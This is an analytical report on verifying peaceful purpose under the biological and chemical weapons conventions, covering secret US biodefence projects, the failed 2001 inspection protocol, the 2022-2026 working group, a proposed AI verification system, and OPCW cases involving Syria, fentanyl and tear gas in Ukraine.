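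The wider reading of the "protective" exception outlasted the three projects. In February 2004 George Korch, deputy director of a new federal biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, spoke at a military pest-control workshop in Florida. One of his slides summarised the centre's threat assessment work as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", which Enemark considers identical to a description of an offensive programme. *Biodefense crossing the line*, by Leitenberg, Leonard and the former UN inspector Richard Spertzel, reports that anyone could download the slides until April, after which the link stopped working.

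### If another state had done it

Several people thought at the time that the United States would have objected if a foreign government had run the same projects. American officials told Miller and colleagues that a country under suspicion would draw "vociferous protests" if it pursued a bomb model, a germ plant and more potent anthrax all at once. A European official told Brugger that the United States would be "the first to point the finger". Tucker thought it would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for doing the same.

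American judgments of other countries support these guesses.

| What another state did | How American officials treated it | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| China published studies of how germs behave in aerosols | The State Department cited the studies in 2005, in a report that found China in violation | Tested in secret how a replica germ bomb spread its contents |
| Cuba was experimenting with anthrax, by unnamed officials' account in 2002 | A senior State Department official said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive effort | Had experimented with anthrax continuously since 1969, by Leitenberg's account |
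| Russia left its defence ministry's sites out of its annual declarations | The State Department mentioned this when it found Russia in violation in 2025 | Left all three projects out of its own declarations |

The American findings also rested on other intelligence, some of it secret, so no item in the table decided a case alone. But Leitenberg asked what kind of evidence could have decided a case. American officials could hardly cite a single test bomb, a round of testing or a small batch of germs, because they considered all of these lawful in their own programme. He found that nobody had answered the question.

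The closest real parallel is the Soviet copying of American germ bombs. A Russian general defended it in 1998 on much the same grounds as the CIA defended Clear Vision, but Yeltsin had already admitted to a weapons programme. Nobody has reported bulk production or filled munitions in the American projects, and their absence is the strongest evidence for the US government's account of its purpose.

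In 1970, Leitenberg thought that a specialist could perhaps tell offensive from defensive research, but only by relying on what he already knew or suspected about the national programme behind it, which made the reasoning circular. A defensive project that deliberately copies an attacker's steps also leaves much the same traces as an attacker would, so, as with the Iraqi trailers, the evidence hardly changes the analyst's prior opinion of the country. Chinese analysts did not share American analysts' reasons for trusting the US government. In April 2001, a senior arms control official in Beijing remarked that defensive research "can easily be offensive".

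### Secrecy and the missing declarations

Openness is one way to break this circle. In 1986 the parties agreed on confidence-building measures in the form of annual declarations about their biological work, and they extended these in 1991. Each state is supposed to describe its high-containment laboratories, biodefence programme and vaccine plants, and to report unusual disease outbreaks. Nobody checks the declarations, and Enemark calls the submissions few and generally poor.

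The United States had held up its own returns as the standard for others, but none of them mentioned the three projects. The biodefence form covers facilities that devote "a substantial proportion" of their resources to the national programme. Leitenberg suspects that the government was relying on this phrase, which might exclude a large contractor with many other customers. He found that the United States had declared some Defense Department work but nothing done for the CIA or the Department of Energy. Tucker thought American officials seemed to imply that the convention itself did not apply to those agencies. If that were true, any state could avoid the convention by moving a project to another ministry.

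Officials had a serious reason for secrecy, because a full account of the attacks that worried them most would show an enemy where the country was weakest. According to Miller and colleagues, the wish to protect such projects also contributed to President Bush's rejection of the draft inspection protocol that summer, though a Pentagon spokeswoman denied any connection.

The convention does not require states to publish anything, so secrecy alone does not make defensive work unlawful. But when the work is secret, outsiders can judge its purpose only from the object produced, which in Clear Vision was most of a bomb. UN inspectors had counted secrecy against Iraq when they judged its plant at Al Hakam. Leonard thought disclosure would have been important evidence of what he called a "clean heart".

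The American government also could not easily vouch for itself. The CIA said that it had briefed White House staff and congressional committees, but Pentagon officials did not tell the White House about the Nevada plant, and former officials said that nobody had briefed President Clinton on any of the projects. Tucker proposed that the United States declare every biodefence project, including classified ones, while leaving out sensitive technical details. This would have given other governments information to weigh against their suspicions about the plant and the anthrax, though it would not have answered the critics who thought the replica illegal whatever its purpose.

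### What became of "peaceful"

Other parties said little. The European Union had not discussed the projects by October 2001. In Geneva, Germany and Australia defended the American programme, and Iran and China criticised it only mildly. The Times article had appeared a week before the attacks of 11 September. No party requested a formal consultative meeting. Leonard told Brugger that marginal and arguable violations rarely become big issues unless some party takes them up for "rather extraneous reasons".

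The parties therefore never ruled on whether protective work may include building part of a weapon. The American example made a broad reading easier to defend, as the European official who spoke to Brugger had feared. In July 2002 a senior Indian defence scientist said his country had tested small amounts of some biological and chemical agents to develop safeguards, and that "no convention stops us from doing that".

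Since 2025 American officials have become more suspicious of research on dangerous germs. In September 2025 President Trump linked the recent pandemic to risky research in a speech to the UN General Assembly. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, Zanders takes "risky" to mean gain-of-function work, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, and observes that it could contribute to weapons development. In October the United States (2025) told a General Assembly committee that it was concerned that some countries were pursuing biological weapons. The intelligence director's June 2026 release also mentioned research on dangerous pathogens, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*.

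Danger alone does not put research in breach of Article I. A government could argue that risky research violates the article's "justification" requirement, because a peaceful aim does not justify making a germ whose dangers far outweigh anything the work could teach. The laboratory would reply that it was studying a threat to prepare a defence, as the Pentagon said of its anthrax plan. A rule strict enough to defeat that reply would also have applied to the virus altered in Saint Louis.

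## Attempts to make peaceful purpose verifiable, 1991 to 2026

Nobody checks the annual declarations from which the United States left out its three biodefence projects. In 1991, at their third review conference, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began to look for a stronger measure. They commissioned a technical study, then spent six and a half years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001. Since 2022 they have been discussing verification again. The difficulty throughout has been finding something outsiders can observe that shows what a laboratory is for.

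### The study of 21 measures

The conference asked government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Diplomats called the group VEREX, short for "verification experts". It met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. Its instructions, which VEREX's *Report* (1993) reprints, repeated Article I almost word for word. The experts were to look for measures that could determine whether a party was complying with the article. They had to judge each measure on several criteria, including how well it separated prohibited from permitted work and how much it would expose trade secrets.

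The experts settled on 21 measures, twelve of which did not require entering a site. Graham Pearson, a former director of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, collects what individual experts wrote about them in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (1997). Several of the off-site measures involved gathering information, for example by reading a country's scientific publications or tracking transfers of biological materials. The experts thought this could show the general pattern of a country's work, reveal inconsistencies and help inspectors decide where to go. But a government can keep its weapons work out of the journals, and satellite or aerial photographs of a plant cannot show what is growing in its tanks.

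The experts most often recommended combining other measures with declarations. One expert wrote that a well-designed set of declarations could build up "a picture of the biological activities in a nation". But a declaration is the holder's own account, so it is useful mainly when somebody can compare it with other information.

The nine on-site measures included interviews, visual inspection, sampling, medical examinations of staff and audits of records. Inspectors who identified a site's main equipment could work out the site's capacity and check its declaration. An audit could test whether the records, the staff's answers and the equipment were consistent. Sampling could identify an organism but not show why it was present, and the group noted technical difficulties even with identification.

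VEREX concluded that no single measure could determine whether a party was breaking Article I, and that some were "inherently not capable" of separating prohibited from permitted activities by themselves. It then examined five combinations of measures. Some improved the chances of telling the two kinds of activity apart, but they could not remove every weakness of the individual measures, and in some cases the weaknesses compounded. The group finally concluded that some combinations could provide useful information, but it did not endorse any of them as a way to verify the convention.

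The study's most useful idea was probably the baseline, a picture of normal activity against which inspectors could judge anything unusual. UNSCOM had one for Iraq's growth medium, but Russia had none for the strains in Odessa. Regular declarations from every country would help analysts estimate how often innocent laboratories look suspicious, which is the figure they need most.

The experts also found that many of the measures would require agreed lists of agents, which they considered difficult to draw up at that stage. The convention's drafters had deliberately avoided lists, but inspectors would need them to know what to look for.

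### How the protocol turned purpose into duties

In September 1994 a special conference set up another group to draft measures that could go into a legally binding instrument. Its mandate, as Dando and Whitby (2025) quote it, called for cheap, unintrusive measures that would cover "all relevant facilities and activities". These aims conflict because so many facilities and activities in biology are relevant. By early 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and full of disputed passages in brackets. Tóth, who chaired this group too, replaced the draft that spring with a 218-page compromise that delegates called the composite text.

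The composite text had three main parts: declarations, visits and investigations. A new international organisation would have run them.

The declarations depended on triggers, the kinds of facility or activity that a government would have had to report whatever their purpose. The triggers included biodefence work, high-containment laboratories, work with listed agents and some kinds of production, such as vaccine manufacture. A laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine would have had to report its work because anthrax was on the list, even if nobody suspected it of wrongdoing.

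The triggers would have made some breaches much easier to establish. Under the convention alone, an accuser who finds anthrax work at an institute has to argue that no peaceful purpose justifies it. Under the protocol, failing to declare the work would itself have been a violation, and inspectors could have established it by comparing the list, the site and the form. Iraq's duty to declare its growth medium worked in the same way.

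Article I would still have defined what counted as a biological weapon. A laboratory could have declared everything and still held more of an agent than its peaceful work justified, and a ministry could have left out a university laboratory by mistake. Some suspicious projects would also have fallen outside the rules on what to declare. The Pentagon's plant in Nevada made only harmless bacteria, so a list of dangerous agents would not have covered it, though a duty to report biodefence projects might have. The declarations would have let inspectors check whether a site matched its description, which is easier than determining what the site was for.

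Staff of the new organisation would then have visited a random selection of declared sites. These "transparency visits" did not imply an accusation. Pearson had argued that such visits were necessary, using routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. They let governments judge one another's good faith, and they may drive a cheater out of declared facilities, because inspectors might come. He would then have to build a secret plant, which would cost more and be hard to explain if discovered.

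The third part would have let a party that suspected a violation request an investigation of a particular facility, an outbreak or an alleged attack. Britain and the United States had no such option in 1990, after Pasechnik's defection. The investigators would have reported facts, and the parties would still have had to decide whether those facts amounted to a breach of Article I.

### Why the United States refused

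In July 2001 more than fifty of the roughly 55 states in the talks said that the composite text should be the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support the text even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons.

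Mahley first said that the United States alone had thousands of facilities relevant to the convention, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they changed constantly. The protocol would cover an almost random selection of them, and visitors would see a random selection of those. If 200 of 10,000 relevant facilities were declared and 10 of those were visited each year, a weapons project at a randomly chosen facility would have a 0.1 per cent chance of a visit in any year. Mahley contrasted this with chemistry, where the main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any sizeable laboratory could be turned to weapons work.

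He also thought that the visits would go to the wrong countries, because most of the world's biological industry is in states that are unlikely to cheat. If visitors did reach a guilty site, they would have almost no chance of finding anything useful. A clean report might then falsely reassure other governments.

His remaining objections concerned secrets. Even a plant's overall capacity can reveal the size of a company's market. The draft allowed companies to withhold information, but a rival or a hostile government could present a refusal as evasion. Mahley said that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant and so the most to lose. If some biodefence work went undeclared, a cheater could hide weapons work among the omissions, but declaring all of it would pose a "truly unbearable" risk to American security. The three secret projects that the New York Times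 revealed six weeks later were reportedly part of what Washington wanted to protect.

Supporters of the protocol had a good answer to the argument about numbers. They expected its three parts together to make a government unsure that it could hide a weapon, and did not expect random visits to find one. Mahley's calculation also does not apply to investigations, which would begin with a suspicion about a specific place. He claimed more broadly that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information, but the record up to 2001 suggests that this was too strong. UNSCOM's inspections had exposed a programme that Iraq was denying, and the visits to Soviet institutes in January 1991 had convinced the American and British specialists, though a defector had told them what to look for.

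The limited evidence on whether inspections would expose commercial secrets favoured the protocol. While VEREX was meeting, Britain held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and the Netherlands and Canada held one at a large vaccine facility. All three governments reported that the access had not compromised confidential information. The Arms Control Association argued that the composite text, with its confidentiality provisions, was generous to the United States on every point Washington considered critical.

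That generosity also weakened the protocol, because a dishonest biodefence programme could use every protection meant for an honest one. Mahley's case rested on the claim that no compromise could be both strict enough to catch cheaters and loose enough to protect secrets. He was probably right that the regular visits would seldom catch anybody.

The stronger reply was that the protocol would be better than nothing. James Leonard, who had negotiated the convention, told a House subcommittee on 10 July 2001 that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing the protocol, despite its imperfections, according to an American government summary of the hearing. The summary was published with Mahley's testimony from the same day (Mahley 2001, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). Mahley himself had set a lower standard at the special conference in 1994, when he said that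 a protocol should provide "an official benchmark for identifying discrepancies or ambiguities" and a way to pursue particular concerns. The composite text would have met that standard, whether or not it could verify compliance.

The talks ended because they worked by consensus. Whitehair and Brugger reported that the United States would not endorse continuing them, and several delegations that wanted to continue could not do so without U.S. support. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), by Richard Guthrie, a British researcher who has long reported on the convention's meetings, points out that the group could have continued if the rules had not required consensus. It might have failed anyway. Mahley quoted one demand from that week that governments dissolve their separate export control arrangements once the protocol took effect, which Washington would never have accepted.

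### The working group since 2022

Verification stayed off the agenda for 21 years. The 2022 review conference then set up a working group on strengthening the convention, though it could not agree on a final declaration. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification, and it may consider "possible legally-binding measures". The parties gave it sixty days of meetings over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but when the December 2025 session closed, delegates had agreed on about half of a draft final report.

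Delegates moved faster in 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed on about 75 per cent of the text in February. By the end of the August session, they had agreed on 93.5 per cent in formal or informal meetings. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, said the figure rose to 98.2 per cent if passages still in brackets were included.

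The percentage measures the amount of text, so it is a poor guide to how much disagreement is left. Agreement on a paragraph is also provisional and lapses if the parties do not adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, some delegations declined to confirm in the plenary what they had accepted in informal talks, which visibly frustrated Meyer.

On verification, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) mainly proposes more talks. This October version, which delegates have since revised, would have the parties set up an open-ended group on compliance and verification, which any party could join, to develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance". Its agenda would include on-site inspection, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would work by consensus and report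 to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Meyer suggested in August 2026 that the existing Working Group might find ways to put some of its decisions into effect in 2027. Verification is the least likely to be among them, because the parties have not yet chosen any measures.

In August 2026 a Dutch diplomat leading the small group on verification found wording for part of the new group's mandate that everyone could accept. According to another United Nations transcript, he told a meeting that three new paragraphs follow the structure of Article I, covering first prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. VEREX had received much the same instructions in 1991. The parties can agree on this wording because they have all already accepted Article I, but the wording leaves open how to check compliance.

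The remaining disputes are partly about who makes decisions. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly supported the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely on the convention, among other subjects. Iran had repeatedly reopened settled points in December 2025. In August it wanted the text on international cooperation to mention Article X specifically, and it would not accept one paragraph on obstacles to cooperation. Russia wanted to keep the rule of consensus in the new bodies and opposed giving a role to the parties' annual meetings. It has blocked all substantive business at those meetings since 2022 because of a dispute over how observers may take part. Russia also wanted the parties to consider its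 proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad, a subject central to its accusations over Ukraine.

The United States raised a different objection in August, when its delegation questioned the references to "legally-binding" verification measures. The Dutch facilitator listed this among the main difficulties. In February, delegations had been divided over whether every measure should be legally binding or some could be voluntary. This matters for the purpose test because a voluntary declaration gives other governments information, but omitting something from it is not a breach. Voluntary measures would therefore lack the main advantage of the 2001 triggers.

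India also asked that any verification arrangement treat all parties equally. This is reasonable for a treaty among equals, but it would recreate the problem Mahley described, with inspectors spending most of their time in countries that nobody suspects. The visits between Russia, Britain and the United States in the 1990s had a similar problem.

Any of these states could block the final report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Staff at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reported in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that controls on transfers of materials and technology were still deeply contested, as they had been in 2001. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the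 report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group will send whatever it adopts to the next review conference, in 2027.

### The proposal for an AI verification system

The United States seemed to change its position on verification in September 2025. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spoke about biological weapons for less than two minutes and did not describe the system. Fluegel (2025), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea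 "brilliant". He urged other governments to use the political opening, although he expected that AI would not solve verification.

American officials gave some details at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. According to Jean Pascal Zanders, who attended and wrote about it in The Trench, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno thought AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag potentially problematic research, monitor supply chains, screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect an attack early and trace its source. DiNanno turned to verification in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would test such a system for verification, the speakers avoided the question. The United States submitted no paper on the proposal to the working group that month. When the August 2026 session opened, the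 only working paper was an Iranian one about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

DiNanno's list is sensible but falls short of verification. Software of this kind would be good at the work VEREX assigned to off-site measures. It could read all the publications from a country's institutes, compare them with procurement records and declarations, and flag inconsistencies. It might also answer part of Mahley's objection, since software can keep track of tens of thousands of laboratories far more easily than a small inspectorate can.

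Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and ten are doing prohibited work. A program that flagged 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories and 1 per cent of the innocent ones would list about 109, of which nine would be guilty. An inspector who chose a site from that list would have about a one in twelve chance of finding a violation, compared with one in a thousand if he chose at random. The list would make it much easier to decide where to inspect, but about eleven of every twelve accusations based on it alone would be false.

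Better software could lower the error rates only if the data differ between peaceful and hostile work, and Fluegel notes that an observer cannot immediately tell the two apart. If two laboratories buy the same materials and publish the same papers, no software can use those records to distinguish them. More computation would not have helped the American analysts who misjudged the Iraqi trailers. A government that knew which traces the software detected could also avoid leaving them, much as Iraq began making its own growth medium.

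The information that reveals purpose is usually inside the programme, in orders, budgets and what people tell one another. A modern AI system could search the documents Iraq handed over in 1995 and check them against production figures in a small fraction of the time inspectors needed. But someone must first obtain such documents, and the convention gives no right to them. In 2001 the United States refused to accept a much smaller intrusion into its own biodefence work.

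The builders of such a system would also have trouble showing that it was accurate. They would need examples of programmes that governments agreed were peaceful or hostile, but few weapons programmes have been confirmed, and some of the most instructive cases remain in dispute. If the system had flagged the CIA's replica bomb, for example, its builders would have had to decide whether to record that as a success or a false alarm.

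## Chemical weapons: the same test with lists, inspectors and votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with compulsory declarations, inspections and majority votes. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Its drafters adapted the test from Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and created a body to apply it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's members have formally decided that one state, Syria, broke the treaty. They based that decision on attacks by Syrian forces, and they have made no comparable decision about a state that merely held chemicals.

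### How the lists fit around the purpose test

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities also fit those purposes. A government that kept no more chlorine than its waterworks needed, but meant to use it in a war, would break this treaty. The first paragraph of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would hardly cover the same conduct with a biological agent.

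Article II also lists the permitted purposes: peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. It defines a toxic chemical very broadly, as anything whose chemical action on living processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals, whatever its origin.

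Such a wide definition gives inspectors little idea where to start, so the drafters added three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what governments have to report and which plants inspectors visit, but not what counts as a weapon.

| Category | Examples | Main limits and triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no uses apart from weapons | Sarin, VX, ricin | At most 1 tonne per state in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
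| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants report from 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspections start at ten times as much |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Plants report above 200 tonnes a year |

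The one-tonne ceiling is a bright-line rule, so a state with two tonnes of sarin is in breach whatever it says the sarin is for. A state below the ceiling still has to pass the purpose test. The CIA's 11 grams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, would have come to about a hundred-thousandth of the permitted tonne, so only its purpose could have made the stock unlawful.

The duty to report is much easier to enforce, because the OPCW's staff need only compare filing dates with the deadline. *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (OPCW, 2026) lists the 72 states that filed on time for 2025, including six with nothing to declare. It also counts 21 states that filed late for 2024 and gives the date on which each state's forms arrived. Inspectors then visit a selection of the declared plants. In March 2026 the British ambassador wanted the number of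 industry inspections restored to 241 a year (Rampling, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

Lists also fall behind the weapons in use. In 2018 a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Novichok agents were not on any schedule until the parties added them with effect from June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent, and the OPCW's analysis showed that it was not on any schedule either. The purpose test covered both poisonings without amendment.

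Each party has one vote in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, and a 41-member Executive Council acts between sessions. The Conference first seeks consensus. If there is none, the chair waits 24 hours and then holds a vote, in which a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast. No state has a veto. The Conference cannot expel a member, as the news organisation Syria Direct explains, but it can suspend a member's rights, recommend that other states take collective measures, and refer grave cases to the United Nations.

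### Syria's chlorine and sarin

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Other countries helped remove and destroy all the chemicals it declared, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But reports of chemical attacks continued, many involving chlorine.

Chlorine is on no schedule because waterworks and plastics makers use it in enormous amounts, and Syria could lawfully own it by the tonne. An inspector who counted the cylinders at a waterworks would have learned almost nothing about their purpose, since any of them could be used to disinfect water or poison people. Inferring purpose from quantity had worked with Iraq's growth medium, but it would have failed here because civilian demand for chlorine was too large.

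The OPCW therefore investigated attacks. Its Fact-Finding Mission established whether somebody had used a toxic chemical, but only a joint OPCW and UN team had the authority to name the culprit. The joint team held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members got around the veto by voting to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for attacks. These staff formed the Investigation and Identification Team.

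The new team's first report, in April 2020, covered three March 2017 attacks on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria. A later decision by OPCW members, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), lists the attacks.

| Date | Attack, as the investigators reconstructed it | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2017 | An Su-22 aircraft from Shayrat airbase dropped an M4000 bomb containing sarin | At least 16 |
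| 25 March 2017 | A helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a cylinder through the roof of the hospital, where it burst and released chlorine | At least 30 |
| 30 March 2017 | An Su-22 from Shayrat dropped another M4000 bomb containing sarin | At least 60 |

The investigators built their case from witness accounts, munition remains and chemical analysis. Impurities in the sarin matched the method Syria had used to make the stock it declared in 2013. The investigators did not need to show why the air force owned chlorine, because dropping a cylinder of it on a hospital is not a peaceful use such as water purification.

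They concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible. This standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt and about the same as the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant. It is a reasonable standard for suspending a government's vote, a far milder penalty than prison. Syria had also refused to cooperate with the team, and a stricter standard would have rewarded that refusal.

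### The vote of April 2021

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all the chemical weapons it still held, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The second demand covered "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention", a double negative taken from Article II. No outsider could have checked whether Syria had met this part of the demand, because it depended on what Syria meant to do with each cylinder.

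Syria did none of the three. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. The vote was 87 in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions, according to the German broadcaster DW. It was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights since its creation in 1997, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

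The proposal passed only because abstentions did not count. The 87 votes in favour were 85 per cent of the votes cast, but only 64 per cent of the 136 states taking part. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have needed 91 votes. Syria could have blocked it alone under the Biological Weapons Convention's practice of consensus.

The question was also suited to a vote, because investigators had already reported what happened and governments had to decide only whether to act on the report. In the 2022 consultation over Ukraine under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments had to judge the facts themselves.

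The Conference then inferred possession from use, finding that the attacks established "by direct implication" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. The inference is very strong for sarin. Syria was supposed to have given up its whole stock by 2014, so a sarin bomb in 2017 meant that it had either hidden some or made more. The inference adds little for chlorine, because an air force can take a cylinder from a waterworks the day before an attack.

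The suspension did not change the government's conduct. In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that states take collective measures against Syria, according to the OPCW's *Speech at the 26th Chemical Weapons Demilitarisation Conference (CWD)* (2024). President Bashar al-Assad's government had still met none of the three demands when rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

### What inspectors found after Assad

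Syria remained bound by the convention, and its new government let the inspectors in. They learned that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones might have been involved in the weapons programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 sites and received over 50,000 pages of documents. Buried barrels contained traces of warfare agents. That month a team in the coastal and central areas found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

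These discoveries confirmed the Conference's 2021 inference that Syria had hidden weapons, but they do not show that the bombs found in 2026 came from the same stock as those dropped on Ltamenah.

The investigators also gained better evidence about old attacks, because the new authorities gave them access to Syrian territory and to original documents. In January 2026 they reported that a helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a unit of Assad's air force, had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. They still used the standard of reasonable grounds, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records.

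Even a cooperative government could lose evidence. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from the old regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to leave them in place because some might count as chemical weapons. When inspectors reached the base in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. Whether a cylinder was a weapon depends on what it held and what somebody meant to do with it, and both are hard to establish from scrap metal.

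The 2021 decision had tied the return of Syria's rights to a report from the Director-General, the head of the OPCW's staff, that Syria had completed all three measures. In November 2025 the Conference changed that condition in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). It let the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. In May 2026 the Director-General reported that Syria had completed none of the three measures.

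Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and on 9 July the Council restored its rights by consensus. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, points out that 19 of the 26 questions about the original declaration were still open. He supports the decision because Syria's obligations and the investigations continue. The suspension was meant to press a government that refused to cooperate, and that government no longer existed. But the episode shows that a political body can relax its own conditions when enough members want to.

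In November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

### Drugs sprayed as law enforcement

Governments have found it harder to agree about chemicals whose users claim a permitted purpose than about sarin bombs, whose purpose is obvious once they are used. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding some 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia could say that it had used the drugs for law enforcement, one of the permitted purposes.

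The wording of Article II gave it some support. Fentanyl is not a riot control agent, because the treaty reserves that term for irritants and similar chemicals whose effects wear off soon after exposure. But the article permits law enforcement "including" domestic riot control, which implies that some other police uses of toxic chemicals are lawful, though the treaty does not specify which ones.

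In December 2021 the Conference voted, over Russia's opposition, for an understanding that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement, a permitted purpose. Members replaced the difficult question of whether an operation was really police work with the simpler question of whether somebody had sprayed the drug. The decision does not affect injections or tablets, and doctors can still use fentanyl.

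The understanding should also affect stockpiles, because a government that kept such drugs in a form made for spraying would now need a justification other than sieges. But fentanyl is not on any of the treaty's schedules, so governments do not have to report stocks of it and routine inspections are unlikely to find them. States that voted against the understanding may also dispute whether a majority can decide what the treaty means for them. A single party could have kept such a loophole open under the biological convention's rule of consensus.

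### Tear gas in Ukraine

The legality of tear gas depends on how it is used. Police may use it to control riots, but Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits riot control agents as a method of warfare. One reason for the rule is that soldiers attacked with gas cannot tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate with chemical weapons.

The OPCW has sent three technical assistance missions to Ukraine at its government's request. They confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches by 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In July 2025, the Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons.

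When samples from the front line contain CS, its purpose is hardly in doubt, but the samples don't show who used it. In March 2026 the OPCW's Director-General said that his staff had no mandate to identify perpetrators outside Syria. In 2018 the members had endorsed the idea of attributing attacks everywhere, but he regarded this as a statement of principle and thought they would have to authorise each new case. Britain had argued that the existing mandates were enough. Meanwhile, the OPCW was offering technical help to Ukraine's own investigators.

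Its staff face a similar limit in Sudan, where further allegations have been made during the civil war. The Director-General said he could not act there on his own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request.

Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. In July 2026 its ambassador to the OPCW said that Ukrainian forces had fired munitions containing chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3 and so cannot count as a riot control agent, which would make its use in battle a more serious breach. Russia asked in July 2025 for an OPCW technical mission of its own. Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the legal and technical terms the following March, and in November the newspaper Izvestia reported that Russia hoped for a visit in 2027.

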